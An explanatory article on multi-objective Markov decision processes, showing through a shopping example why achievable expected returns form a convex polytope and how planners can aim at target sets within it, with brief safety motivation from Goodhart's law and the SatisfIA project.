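# Achievable sets of expected returns in multi-objective Markov decision processes, and target sets placed inside them

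## What does it mean to give a planner a target set?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of acting step by step when chance affects what happens next. Operations researchers use MDPs for inventories, queues and maintenance schedules. MDPs are also the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its behaviour from feedback. In an ordinary MDP, every step yields one number, the reward, and the planner looks for the way of acting with the largest expected sum of rewards. But many tasks involve several quantities. For example, a delivery takes time, costs money and sometimes breaks the goods. A multi-objective MDP keeps these quantities separate, so each way of acting has a vector of expected sums, one for each quantity.

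When returns are vectors, it may be unclear which is largest, since one policy may be faster and another cheaper. Someone has to tell the planner which vectors are acceptable. One proposal is to give it a target set, a region of vectors, and ask for a policy whose expected returns lie in that region. Whether such a policy exists depends on which vectors are achievable. In a finite MDP, these form a bounded region with flat sides, called the achievable set.

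### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the planner can be in, and a set of actions. For every state s and action a, it specifies the probability that doing a in s leads to each successor state s′. These transition probabilities depend only on s and a, not on how the planner reached s, which is why the process is called "Markov". Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, work with finite MDPs that are also acyclic, meaning that the planner can never return to a state it has left. It therefore eventually reaches a terminal state, where the episode ends.

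A small shopping problem illustrates this. It is adapted from one by Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of that paper, and his collaborators. Their version tracks only the number of apples, and the version below adds the euros spent, a bus fare and a premium pack.

| State | Action | Change (apples, euros) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | (0, 0) | The episode ends |
| Home | Walk | (0, 0) | The market, for certain |
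| Home | Take the bus | (0, 1) | The market with probability 2/3; otherwise the episode ends |
| Market | Buy one pack | (3, 3) | The episode ends |
| Market | Buy two packs | (6, 6) | The episode ends |
| Market | Buy one premium pack | (3, 6) | The episode ends |

Apples and euros are evaluation metrics, quantities that change at each step and that we add up over the episode. With d metrics, each transition from s through a to s′ gives a vector f(s, a, s′) of d numbers. Dima and colleagues call this vector the Delta, and the sum of all Deltas in an episode the Total. The corresponding terms in reinforcement learning are reward and return, but those imply that more is better, which isn't assumed for an evaluation metric such as room temperature.

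The bus makes the Total random, so planners compare ways of acting by the expected total, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible Totals. Suppose the shopper takes the bus and, on arrival, buys one pack. With probability 2/3 the Total is (3, 4), and with probability 1/3 it is (0, 1), meaning no apples and one euro spent. The expected total is 2/3 · (3, 4) + 1/3 · (0, 1) = (2, 3). *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) allows endless processes, so it multiplies the change at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1, to keep the infinite sum finite. The shopping trip has only two steps, so it doesn't need discounting.

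A policy is the planner's complete rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, and the shopping problem has nine of these because there are three choices at home and three at the market. A randomized policy instead fixes probabilities over the actions. Either kind may also use memory, which Dima and colleagues formalize as a finite set of memory states. At each step, the policy uses the current state and memory state to draw an action and the next memory state. A shopper with memory could buy two packs after walking and one after riding the bus. A memoryless policy cannot do that, because the market is the same state either way. Memory does not widen the range of expected totals, but a planner that aims at a region still needs it to keep track of what it has left to achieve.

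In an ordinary MDP with one reward, randomizing never helps, because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two costs where it does help. The planner makes a single choice, left or right. Going left costs γ/(1−γ) on the first measure and nothing on the second, and going right does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, the two deterministic policies cost (9, 0) and (0, 9). Choosing between them with a fair coin toss has expected cost (4.5, 4.5), which no deterministic policy attains, and no other policy improves on one cost without doing worse on the other.

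### Convex sets, hulls and simplices

Nails in a board illustrate most of the geometry needed to understand averages of vectors. If you stretch a rubber band around nails placed anywhere on the board and let go, it snaps tight around the outermost ones. The region it encloses is the convex hull of the nails, and the corners where the band bends are the hull's vertices. Removing nails from the interior wouldn't change the hull.

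A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The region inside the band is convex, but a crescent is not. The convex hull of points x₁, …, xₖ consists of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The hull of finitely many points, in any number of dimensions, is called a polytope. On the board it is a polygon, and in space it is a solid with flat faces. A polytope is also the bounded region that satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, each of which excludes everything on one side of a line or plane.

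A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 vertices, the fewest a full-dimensional polytope can have. It is a segment on a line, a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in space. Each point in a simplex is a weighted average of the vertices in exactly one way. A square lacks this property, since its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. Having only one set of weights per point greatly helps algorithms that have to track a point from one shape to another.

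In planning, each nail marks the expected total of one deterministic policy. A planner can also choose between two policies by lottery at the start and follow the chosen one to the end. The lottery's expected total lies on the line between the two nails, at a point set by the odds. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) defines its "mixed policies" as lotteries of this kind. The achievable set is the whole region inside the band.

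### Three ways to instruct the planner

The oldest way to avoid the difficulty with vectors is to choose a weight for each metric and maximize the weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a case where this is natural. Each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market, so prices supply the weights. Suppose an apple is worth w euros to the household and the planner maximizes w · apples − euros. The best policy is to walk and buy two packs if w is above 1, and to stay at home if w is below 1. At exactly 1, staying, buying one pack and buying two packs all tie. So no value of w makes the planner aim for a moderate amount, such as about two and a half apples, even if that is what the household wants.

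A threshold instruction sets a separate bound on each metric. In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), this appears as an achievability query, which checks whether some achievable vector r has every component at least (or, for costs, at most) the matching component of a threshold vector t. For the query "at least 2.25 apples for at most 4.25 euros", the answer is yes, because walking to buy one pack has an expected total of (3, 3). The idea is close to what Herbert Simon named satisficing, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as behaviour organized around an aspiration level and not an optimum. But a threshold bounds a metric on only one side, so a planner that pushes the metric as high as possible still complies with "at least".

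The user names a convex target set, and the planner must find a policy whose expected total falls inside it. Miryoosefi and colleagues pose this as a "feasibility problem" in reinforcement learning and point out that earlier work on constrained MDPs handled only orthant constraints, which put a separate bound on each quantity. A general convex set can also constrain the quantities jointly. In their grid-world experiments, the planner had to keep its path short, rarely hit a rock, and spread its visits almost evenly over the grid. The evenness requirement is a joint constraint because it depends on all the visit counts together.

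Dima and colleagues call the target set an aspiration set and require it to be a convex polytope. Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, at no more than one euro each. The corresponding set contains all (o, a, c) with o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10. Separate bounds on oranges, apples and cost cannot express this order, because the acceptable number of oranges depends on the number of apples. The shape of the set specifies which trade-offs the user accepts, and the planner never combines the metrics into a single score.

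For the shopping problem, the aspiration set is the square [2.25, 2.75] × [3.75, 4.25], meaning 2.5 apples for 4 euros, with a tolerance of 0.25 on each. Walking to buy one pack meets the threshold instruction above but misses this square, because it gets too many apples for too little money. Few shoppers would mind spending too little, so the lower bound on euros is artificial. It stands in for quantities such as a drug dose, where too little is as wrong as too much.

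### Why anyone would want this

The case for target sets starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures exactly what one wants. Designers usually end up maximizing a proxy instead. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam marks track understanding until students have enough reason to cheat. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in small artificial MDPs (grids, cliffs, random transition tables and trees). They sampled a true reward and a series of proxies at growing distance from it, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That is often enough to worry about, but most experiments did not show the drop, and the study did not test target sets as a remedy.

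SatisfIA, a research project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), starts from this distrust. Its team of about 15 part-time volunteers designs agents whose goals are ranges. For example, a climate-managing system should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP. The *SatisfIA* proposal for the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for volunteers, describes an AI butler that should make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, within ten minutes and for at most a dollar, and succeed at least 95% of the time. The team wants to avoid instructions like "as much tea as fast and cheap as possible". It argues that a range is usually easier to hit than a maximum, so the planner can choose among many adequate policies and use that freedom to improve safety. The team also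 distinguishes its approach from satisficing, arguing that a satisficer still has an objective of which more is better and simply stops early.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the related ideas of satisficers, which take the first action above some threshold, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the top few percent of actions. It concludes that these agents lose significant performance, because the restriction applies uniformly to all their planning, and that they are unlikely to be worth that loss as a safeguard. The criticism doesn't mention target sets, but it also applies to them when the user would like more than the target allows. A planner making a cup of tea would lose nothing by aiming for a target set, but one working on drug discovery could lose most of the value.

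A bounded request can still be harmful, since a planner could pursue exactly 2.5 apples by ruthless means. A target set over badly chosen metrics is as misspecified as a badly chosen reward. For safety, Dima and colleagues supplement the target set with criteria for choosing among the actions that still fit it, such as a preference for actions with few side effects.

### A promise about averages

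Dima and colleagues define a policy as fulfilling an aspiration when its expected total lies in the aspiration set. The total in any single episode may still fall outside the set. In the shopping problem, the apples always total 0, 3 or 6, so no trip can end inside the square, even when the policy fulfils the aspiration.

Whether an average is the right thing to control depends on the task. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, which can sensibly care about average power use and average delay, with a patient who will undergo a treatment once and wants to know how good their own outcome is likely to be. If outcomes are scored by a weighted sum of the objectives, scoring the average outcome gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual outcomes. With other scoring rules, the two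 can disagree completely. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's expected totals are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet it scores zero in every episode. This can happen when the score multiplies the two totals and each episode produces only one of the two goods.

Some concerns about single episodes can be expressed as expectations, using a method that Dima and colleagues describe. Suppose an additional metric totals 1 if a certain event happens by the end of the episode and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected total is the probability of the event, so "come home without apples at most one time in ten" becomes an upper bound of 0.1 on that expected total.

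## Which expected returns can a policy achieve?

Choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode can achieve any point in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' expected returns. No policy can achieve a point outside this hull, even if it randomizes partway through an episode or bases later choices on earlier ones. The standard proof represents each policy by its expected number of visits to each state-action pair, because the policy affects expected returns only through these numbers.

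### Seven plans for a shopping trip

Three of the nine deterministic policies in the shopping problem keep the shopper at home. They differ only in what the shopper would buy at the market, which the shopper never reaches, so they are effectively one plan, with expected total (0, 0). Each of the other six combines a way of travelling with a purchase.

| Expected total (apples, euros) | One pack | Two packs | One premium pack |
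|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Take the bus | (2, 3) | (4, 5) | (2, 5) |

Each bus entry is two thirds of the entry above it, plus one euro for the fare.

The smallest convex region containing the seven points has corners at (0, 0), (6, 6), (3, 6) and (2, 5). The point (3, 3) lies on the edge from (0, 0) to (6, 6), while (2, 3) and (4, 5) lie inside. With a for expected apples and e for expected euros, the region consists of all points with e ≥ a, e ≤ 6, e ≤ a + 3 and e ≤ 2.5a. On average, the shopper therefore pays at least one euro per apple, spends at most six euros, spends at most three euros more than the apples would cost at one euro each, and pays at most 2.5 euros per apple. The aspiration square around (2.5, 4) lies inside this region, although it contains none of the seven points.

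### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, written x(s, a). In an acyclic model the planner acts in a given state at most once per episode, so x(s, a) is the probability that it reaches state s and takes action a there. Suppose the shopper tosses a fair coin at home. On heads they walk and buy two packs, and on tails they take the bus and buy one pack if they arrive. Then x(home, walk) and x(home, bus) are both 1/2, x(market, two) is 1/2, x(market, one) is 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, and the remaining entries are 0.

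Visits have to add up. The shopper acts at home exactly once, and acts at the market as often as they arrive there:

x(home, stay) + x(home, walk) + x(home, bus) = 1

x(market, one) + x(market, two) + x(market, premium) = x(home, walk) + ⅔ · x(home, bus)

For the coin-tossing shopper, both sides of the second equation equal 5/6. In general, let p₀(s) be the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Every non-terminal state s′ then has a flow constraint, with the planner's actions in s′ on the left and its arrivals there on the right:

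Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

In many problems with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps, the planner can return to a state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) handles these problems by making a separate copy of the states for each time step. "Home on Monday" and "home on Tuesday" become different states, so the copied model is acyclic. A memoryless policy for the copied model corresponds to a policy for the original model that can depend on the time step as well as the state.

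With discounting, a visit at step t counts only γ^t. To get the constraint for this case, Grand-Clément separates the visits at step 0, which contribute p₀(s′), from all later ones. Each later visit to s′ follows one step after some pair (s, a), and the extra step multiplies its weight by γ:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a)

The entries now sum to 1/(1−γ). Some papers, including *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), multiply each entry by 1−γ so that the table becomes a probability distribution.

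The constraints are one linear equation for each state and one linear inequality, x(s, a) ≥ 0, for each state-action pair. The entries are also bounded, because an acyclic episode has no more steps than the model has states. The tables that satisfy the constraints therefore form a polytope. For the shopping trip, the table has six entries constrained by two equations, so the polytope has four dimensions.

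### Why memory adds nothing

The flow constraints hold however the planner chooses its actions, so every policy, with or without memory, has an occupancy measure in the polytope. To show that memory is unnecessary, we must also show that every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some memoryless policy.

A policy has occupancy measure x if it takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), the share of visits to s that go to a. In a state without visits, it may take any action. In an acyclic model, we can prove that the policy's occupancy measure is x by induction over the states in the order in which they can occur. The initial distribution p₀ gives the right starting frequencies. If the policy visits all earlier states with the right frequency, it also takes their actions with the right frequency, and the flow constraint then fixes the frequency of the next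 state. With discounting, the flow equations for a given memoryless policy have exactly one solution, so the policy's occupancy measure is again x.

Applied to the coin-tossing shopper, the recipe produces a second shopper who chooses by a fair coin toss at home. At the market, this shopper buys two packs with probability (1/2) / (5/6) = 3/5 and one pack with probability 2/5, regardless of how they got there. Both shoppers have expected returns of 4 apples and 4.5 euros.

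The equivalence holds only for expected totals, and the two shoppers' trips differ. The shopper with memory never spends seven euros, while the memoryless one does on one trip in five, by paying the fare and then buying two packs. If the household minds seven-euro trips, the model has to record the fare in the state by splitting the market into "market on foot" and "market by bus". Memoryless policies can then do what previously took memory.

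Averaging the two plans separately in each state means flipping a fair coin at home and another at the market, which gives an expected total of (3.75, 4.25) instead of (4, 4.5). Walkers reach the market more often than bus riders, and walkers buy two packs, so the fair coin at the market underweights the larger purchase. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes the same difference in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying the recorded behaviour of experts. A program trained on a mixture of two experts' records converges to their average occupancy measure if it fits whole trajectories, and to their average policy if it fits each state separately.

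Different memoryless policies can share an occupancy measure, as the three stay-at-home policies do. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that such policies can differ only in states they never visit.

### Why the corners are deterministic

A policy's expected total is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of x(s, a) times the expected Delta of that pair. For the shopper:

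apples = 3 · x(market, one) + 6 · x(market, two) + 3 · x(market, premium)

euros = x(home, bus) + 3 · x(market, one) + 6 · x(market, two) + 6 · x(market, premium)

These formulas are linear in x but not in the policy's probabilities. The expected number of apples depends on the chance of reaching the market multiplied by the chance of each purchase there, and a longer episode would involve products of more probabilities. The entries of the visit table already include these products.

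A vertex of a polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. Suppose a policy randomizes in some state that it sometimes visits, taking action a with probability p. An acyclic episode visits the state at most once, so drawing the action before the episode starts would make no difference. The policy's occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average, with weights p and 1−p, of the measures of two policies, one that always takes a in that state and one that never does. It lies strictly between them and is not a vertex, so every vertex comes from a deterministic policy.

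Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a vertex. Its table has a zero for every action the policy does not take. If the table were an average of two others, both would have zeros in the same places, because no entry can be negative. Both would then describe the same plan as the original. The four-dimensional polytope of the shopping trip therefore has exactly seven vertices, one for each plan.

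The map from tables to expected totals is linear, so it preserves weighted averages. Every table is a weighted average of the vertices, so every expected total is the same weighted average of the deterministic policies' expected totals. The achievable set is therefore the convex hull of those totals. The map reduces four dimensions to two, and some vertices map to points inside the achievable set or along its edges, such as (2, 3), (4, 5) and (3, 3).

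Dima and colleagues give a shorter argument. They consider only memoryless policies, which suffice by the occupancy argument, and use the fact that each corner of a polytope is the best point for some weighting of the metrics. Maximizing a weighted sum is an ordinary single-reward problem, which always has a deterministic solution. The weights may have to be negative. For example, the corner (2, 5) is the best point for the score e − 1.5a, which rewards spending and penalizes apples. This corner scores 2, and no other plan scores more than 1.5.

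This shopper's tastes would be odd, and most work on multi-objective planning ignores such corners. It concentrates on the Pareto front, the achievable vectors that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. When more of every objective is better, the front consists of the faces whose outward-pointing direction has no negative component, as *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* illustrates. For a shopper who wants apples and dislikes spending, the front is the single edge from (0, 0) to (6, 6). A planner with a target set also needs the other three edges, because the target may lie anywhere in the region.

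Listing all deterministic policies, as the table above does, works only for toy problems because, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Fifty states with three actions each give about 7 × 10²³ policies. Practical methods instead build the achievable set backwards from the end of the episode or find its corners one at a time.

Reaching a given point takes far fewer policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points in the set, so three plans are enough for two metrics. One of the lotteries that reach (2.5, 4), the centre of the aspiration square, has the shopper stay at home with probability 1/4, walk to buy two packs with probability 1/4, and take the bus to buy a premium pack with probability 1/2.

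### Planners that may not randomize

These results require a planner who can randomize, which is not always possible. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners that a decision depends partly on a random number generator. A planner restricted to deterministic policies can achieve only the seven points, none of which lies in the aspiration square.

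When only deterministic plans are allowed, a Pareto-optimal plan also need not be optimal under any weighting. Suppose the price of one pack rises to 3.5 euros. Walking to buy one pack then yields (3, 3.5), and no other deterministic plan gets at least as many apples for as little money. But this plan is not the best under any weighting, because either buying two packs or staying at home scores higher, whatever an apple is worth. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another example in which weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal policies when the planner may use only deterministic ones. Allowing lotteries removes the problem, since tossing a coin between staying at home and buying two packs yields (3, 3) on average, which is as many apples as (3, 3.5) for less money.

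Some goals cannot be achieved with a deterministic policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) considers goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. One is to spread visits as evenly as possible, which a policy that always takes the same action in the same state generally cannot do.

### Episodes that may never end

Without discounting, the expected total of an endless process may be infinite or undefined. Suppose the shopper could put off the trip by a day as often as they liked, paying one euro for a snack each time. Expected spending would have no upper limit, so the achievable set would be unbounded and could not be a polytope. A shopper who put off the trip forever would spend an infinite amount. A metric that can both rise and fall may have no total at all. If it goes up by one on odd days and down by one on even days, its running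 total alternates between 1 and 0.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study undiscounted models that exclude these cases. They call a model absorbing if, under every policy, the process reaches a final set of states in finite expected time and earns nothing afterwards. In a finite model, the flow argument then works with γ = 1. Their setting also allows infinitely many states, for which they need a stronger condition, called uniformly absorbing. Roughly, the expected number of steps remaining after step n must shrink to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for all policies.

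Under that condition, they prove that lotteries over d + 1 deterministic memoryless policies reach every expected total that any policy reaches. They believe this result was new even for a single reward. The achievable set is therefore still the convex hull of the deterministic memoryless policies' expected totals, but it may not be a polytope. For example, suppose the planner moves to state n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and chooses there between a Delta of (0, 0) and one of (1, 1/n), after which the episode ends. Each state contributes edges with a different slope, so the achievable set has infinitely many corners, and an algorithm that stores the corners could only approximate it.

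### Averages over time

Controllers for systems such as communication networks run indefinitely, and their designers often care about the average cost per step. The occupancy measure then records the long-run fraction of time that the process spends on each state-action pair. Its entries sum to 1, and the flow constraints lose the term p₀ because the starting state no longer matters. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that, for finite unichain models, the achievable cost vectors again form a polytope with deterministic policies at its vertices. A model is unichain if, under any given memoryless policy, the process ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts.

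They also show that two policies at neighbouring vertices of the occupancy polytope differ in only one state, so a planner can move along the edge between them by randomizing in that state. Suppose the policies spend fractions ν₁ and ν₂ of their time there. To reach the point with weight b on the first vertex and 1−b on the second, the planner must take the first policy's action in that state with probability bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1−b)ν₂). In an acyclic model this probability is b, because both policies make the same choices on the way to the state and so reach it equally often.

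Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor that reports to a receiver over an unreliable channel. Each vertex of the Pareto front comes from a threshold rule, which sends a report once the last one received is old enough, so they could trace the whole front without solving any optimization over policies.

If the model is not unichain, memory matters. Suppose a planner starts in room A and can move to room B but cannot return. A memoryless policy that moves with any positive probability ends up in B and spends almost all its time there. To split the expected time equally between the rooms, the planner has to toss a coin once and remember the result. Luo and Pappas show that mixtures of deterministic policies still achieve all occupancy measures in such models, even though memoryless policies do not.

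Luo and Pappas state their polytope theorem for all policies, but they define average cost as the upper limit of the running average, and under that definition the theorem holds only for policies whose running averages converge. Take a model with one state and two actions, which cost (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a policy that alternates between them in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Each running average keeps returning to about 2/3, so the policy's cost vector is (2/3, 2/3), which lies off the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The restriction doesn't affect their Pareto front, because oscillating like this only raises the cost, but it matters for a planner that aims at a target set rather than the lowest cost.

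### Metrics that follow different models

So far, all metrics have shared a single visit table, which requires one set of transition probabilities. That single set may not exist if the planner has two rival models of the world and wants an acceptable total under each. Grand-Clément treats each model's return as a separate objective and shows what changes, using an example with one state, two actions and γ = 1/2. In model 1, action a₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while a₂ gives no reward and lets it continue. In model 2, a₂ gives a reward of 4 and ends the process, while a₁ gives no reward and lets it continue.

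A memoryless policy that takes a₁ with probability q has returns 2q/(1+q) in model 1 and 8(1−q)/(2−q) in model 2. As q runs from 0 to 1, these points trace a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0). The curve is not a convex set, since the midpoint of its endpoints, (0.5, 2), is not on it. With memory, the achievable set is the quadrilateral with corners (0, 4), (0.5, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 0). At q = 1/2 the memoryless policy gets about (0.67, 2.67), while a policy with memory can get about (0.67, 3.33).

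Memory helps because it lets the planner learn from what happens, which a memoryless planner cannot do. If the planner takes a₁ and the process goes on, model 2 must be true, so the planner can then take a₂ and collect the 4, discounted to 2. This gives the corner (1, 2).

Grand-Clément proves that the achievable set remains closed, bounded and convex when the models differ, as long as the planner may use its full history. The set for memoryless policies can lose its convexity. Maximizing a weighted sum of the returns is an ordinary one-reward problem when the transitions are shared, but with two different models even maximizing the plain average is NP-hard. Discounting two metrics at different rates also gives the planner two different models in effect, because a discount factor γ acts like a probability 1−γ that the process ends at each step.

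## How is the whole achievable set computed?

A planner can find the achievable set without listing every policy. It can work backwards from the end of the episode, as in an ordinary MDP, but store a set of vectors for each state instead of a single number. It can also solve a series of one-reward problems, each of which yields a corner of the set and a boundary that the set cannot cross.

### Working backwards with sets

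Planners solve an ordinary MDP with the Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action is the expected reward of the step plus the value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. With several metrics, let V(s) be the achievable set from state s, and Q(s, a) the achievable set after taking action a in s. A terminal state has V(s) = {0}. For the other states:

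Q(s, a) = ⊕ₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V(s′) )

V(s) = convex hull of all the sets Q(s, a) together

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all vectors you can get by adding a point of one set to a point of the other. The recursion shifts each successor's set by the Delta of the step, scales it by the probability of reaching that successor, and adds up the results. The sum allows every combination of points because the planner sees which successor it has reached before it acts again, so it can pursue a different point in each. The convex hull replaces the maximum of the ordinary recursion because the planner can choose its action at random.

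At the market, each purchase ends the episode, so each Q is a single point. V(market) is the triangle with corners (3, 3), (6, 6) and (3, 6). At home, staying gives the point (0, 0), and walking gives the market's triangle unchanged. Taking the bus costs one euro and reaches the market with probability 2/3:

Q(home, bus) = ⅔ · ((0, 1) + V(market)) ⊕ ⅓ · {(0, 1)}

This shrinks the triangle to two thirds of its size and moves it up by one euro, so its corners are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 5). The hull of the point and the two triangles has corners (0, 0), (6, 6), (3, 6) and (2, 5). This is the same region found from the list of seven plans.

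The bus leads to only one state in which the shopper has a choice, so the Minkowski sum above only shifts a triangle. Suppose instead that a bus that fails to reach the market stops at a kiosk, where the shopper can buy three apples for six euros or nothing. The kiosk's set is the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 6), which shrinks by a factor of three to the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Adding each end of this segment to each corner of the bus triangle gives six points. Five are the corners of the new Q(home, bus): (2, 3), (4, 5), (5, 7), (3, 7) and (2, 5). The sixth, (3, 5), lies inside it.

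The points chosen for different successors may not all be achievable by a single memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current state and time. Feinstein and colleagues illustrate this with two states, A and B. Chance moves the planner between them regardless of its actions, and each step has cost (1, 0) for going left or (0, 1) for going right. The planner can achieve the cost of always going left when it starts from A, and the cost of always going right when it starts from B, but no memoryless policy achieves both, because paths from A and B pass through the same states. The recursion still holds for each starting state, because a planner with memory can follow a different policy depending on where the first step leads, and some memoryless policy has the same expected total from that starting state.

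In an acyclic model, one backward pass computes the sets. If the planner can return to a state, that state's set depends on itself, so the planner has to start from a guess and repeat the recursion. With discounting, the influence of the guess shrinks by a factor γ each round. For γ = 0.9, about 0.5% remains after 50 rounds. Feinstein and colleagues treat the infinite-horizon case as a fixed-point problem, since the recursion leaves the true collection of value functions unchanged. The empty set also satisfies the recursion, but they prove that the true collection is the largest bounded solution. Their proof applies the recursion repeatedly to any element of a bounded solution. Each application fixes one more step of a policy, and the undetermined remainder shrinks to zero, so the element must be the value function of an actual policy.

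### Convex hull value iteration

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) turns this recursion into an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. The algorithm stores only the corners of each Q(s, a), since these determine the rest of the set. Scaling and shifting a hull means scaling and shifting its corners. The simplest way to add two hulls is to add every pair of corners, one from each hull, and discard the sums that aren't corners of the result.

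The stored hulls provably contain the solution of every weighted-sum problem. For a weight vector w, the largest value of w · x over a Minkowski sum is the sum of the largest values over its parts, and the largest value over a hull is the largest value over the points that generate it. Taking the largest value of w · x at every step therefore turns the recursion for sets into the ordinary recursion for the single reward w · f, so a user can change the weights afterwards without planning again.

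Their introductory example is a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. The point (0.7, 0.4) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so the fourth stash is never the best choice for a guinea pig that values food by a weighted sum, and the algorithm drops it.

Barrett and Narayanan also tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent collects two resources and carries them home. On two of the squares, an enemy attacks 10% of the time. The reward had three components, one for being attacked and one for each resource, and the discount factor was 0.9. Six policies were optimal for some nonnegative weighting, from going straight to one resource while avoiding both enemies to fetching both resources through both enemies. They left out policies that are optimal only when a resource or safety has negative weight,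 because they considered these of no value for the task.

### The front is only part of the boundary

Most later work also leaves out the negative weights. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes a version that removes dominated points from every set, meaning points that another point matches or beats on all objectives. For a shopper who wants apples and dislikes spending, this removes the premium pack at the market, because (3, 3) offers as many apples for less. That leaves only the segment from (3, 3) to (6, 6). At home it also removes the bus, because walking gets the same apples without the fare. The result is the edge from (0, 0) to (6, 6), which is the Pareto front.

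Instead of the whole front, a planner can store a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every nonnegative weighting of the objectives. In the shopping problem, staying at home and walking to buy two packs form such a set. It can leave out walking to buy one pack, which at best ties with the other two. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that lotteries over the policies in a convex coverage set reach every point on the Pareto front, provided that each lottery mixes neighbouring policies. According to the survey, the multi-objective literature often uses "convex hull" for only the part of the hull that is optimal under positive weights. In geometry, the term refers to the whole region.

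The achievable set is larger than both. With targets given in apples and euros, (2.5, 4) is achievable but (1, 5) is not, because the shopper can't spend more than 2.5 euros per apple on average. That limit comes from the edge between (0, 0) and (2, 5). Pruning removes this edge, so from the front a planner can tell only that both targets are worse than something it could do.

Pruning is safe when more of every objective is better. The survey notes that if the user's preferences don't have this form, and nothing else is known about them, a planner cannot discard any policy. A target set doesn't have this form, because gaining apples can take the shopper out of the square. If lotteries are allowed, the planner can discard every policy whose expected return isn't a corner of the polytope, but it still has to keep the corners at (3, 6) and (2, 5).

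### Weighted-sum queries

The other method uses an ordinary MDP solver to answer weighted-sum queries. In each query, we choose a positive or negative weight for each metric and solve the MDP with the weighted sum as its only reward. For the score e − 1.5a from the previous section, the solver returns the plan to take the bus and buy the premium pack, which has expected total (2, 5) and score 2.

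This shows that the point (2, 5) is achievable and that every achievable point satisfies e − 1.5a ≤ 2, because otherwise the solver would have found a better plan. The inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line or plane. After several queries, the hull of the points found lies inside the achievable set and is an inner approximation of it. The intersection of the half-spaces contains the achievable set and is an outer approximation.

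Suppose the planner first asks for the most apples, the fewest apples, the highest spending and the lowest spending. The outer approximation is then the square from (0, 0) to (6, 6), with an area of 36. If the solver breaks the tie for highest spending by choosing the premium pack, the inner approximation is the triangle (0, 0), (6, 6), (3, 6), with an area of 9. The achievable set itself has an area of 10.5.

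To choose where to look next, the planner can use optimistic linear support, developed by Diederik Roijers and co-authors, which picks the weights that could most improve the current set of policies (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*). It is optimistic because it treats the whole gap between the approximations as if it might be achievable. The method normally uses nonnegative weights and finds only the front, but the same idea works for weights in every direction.

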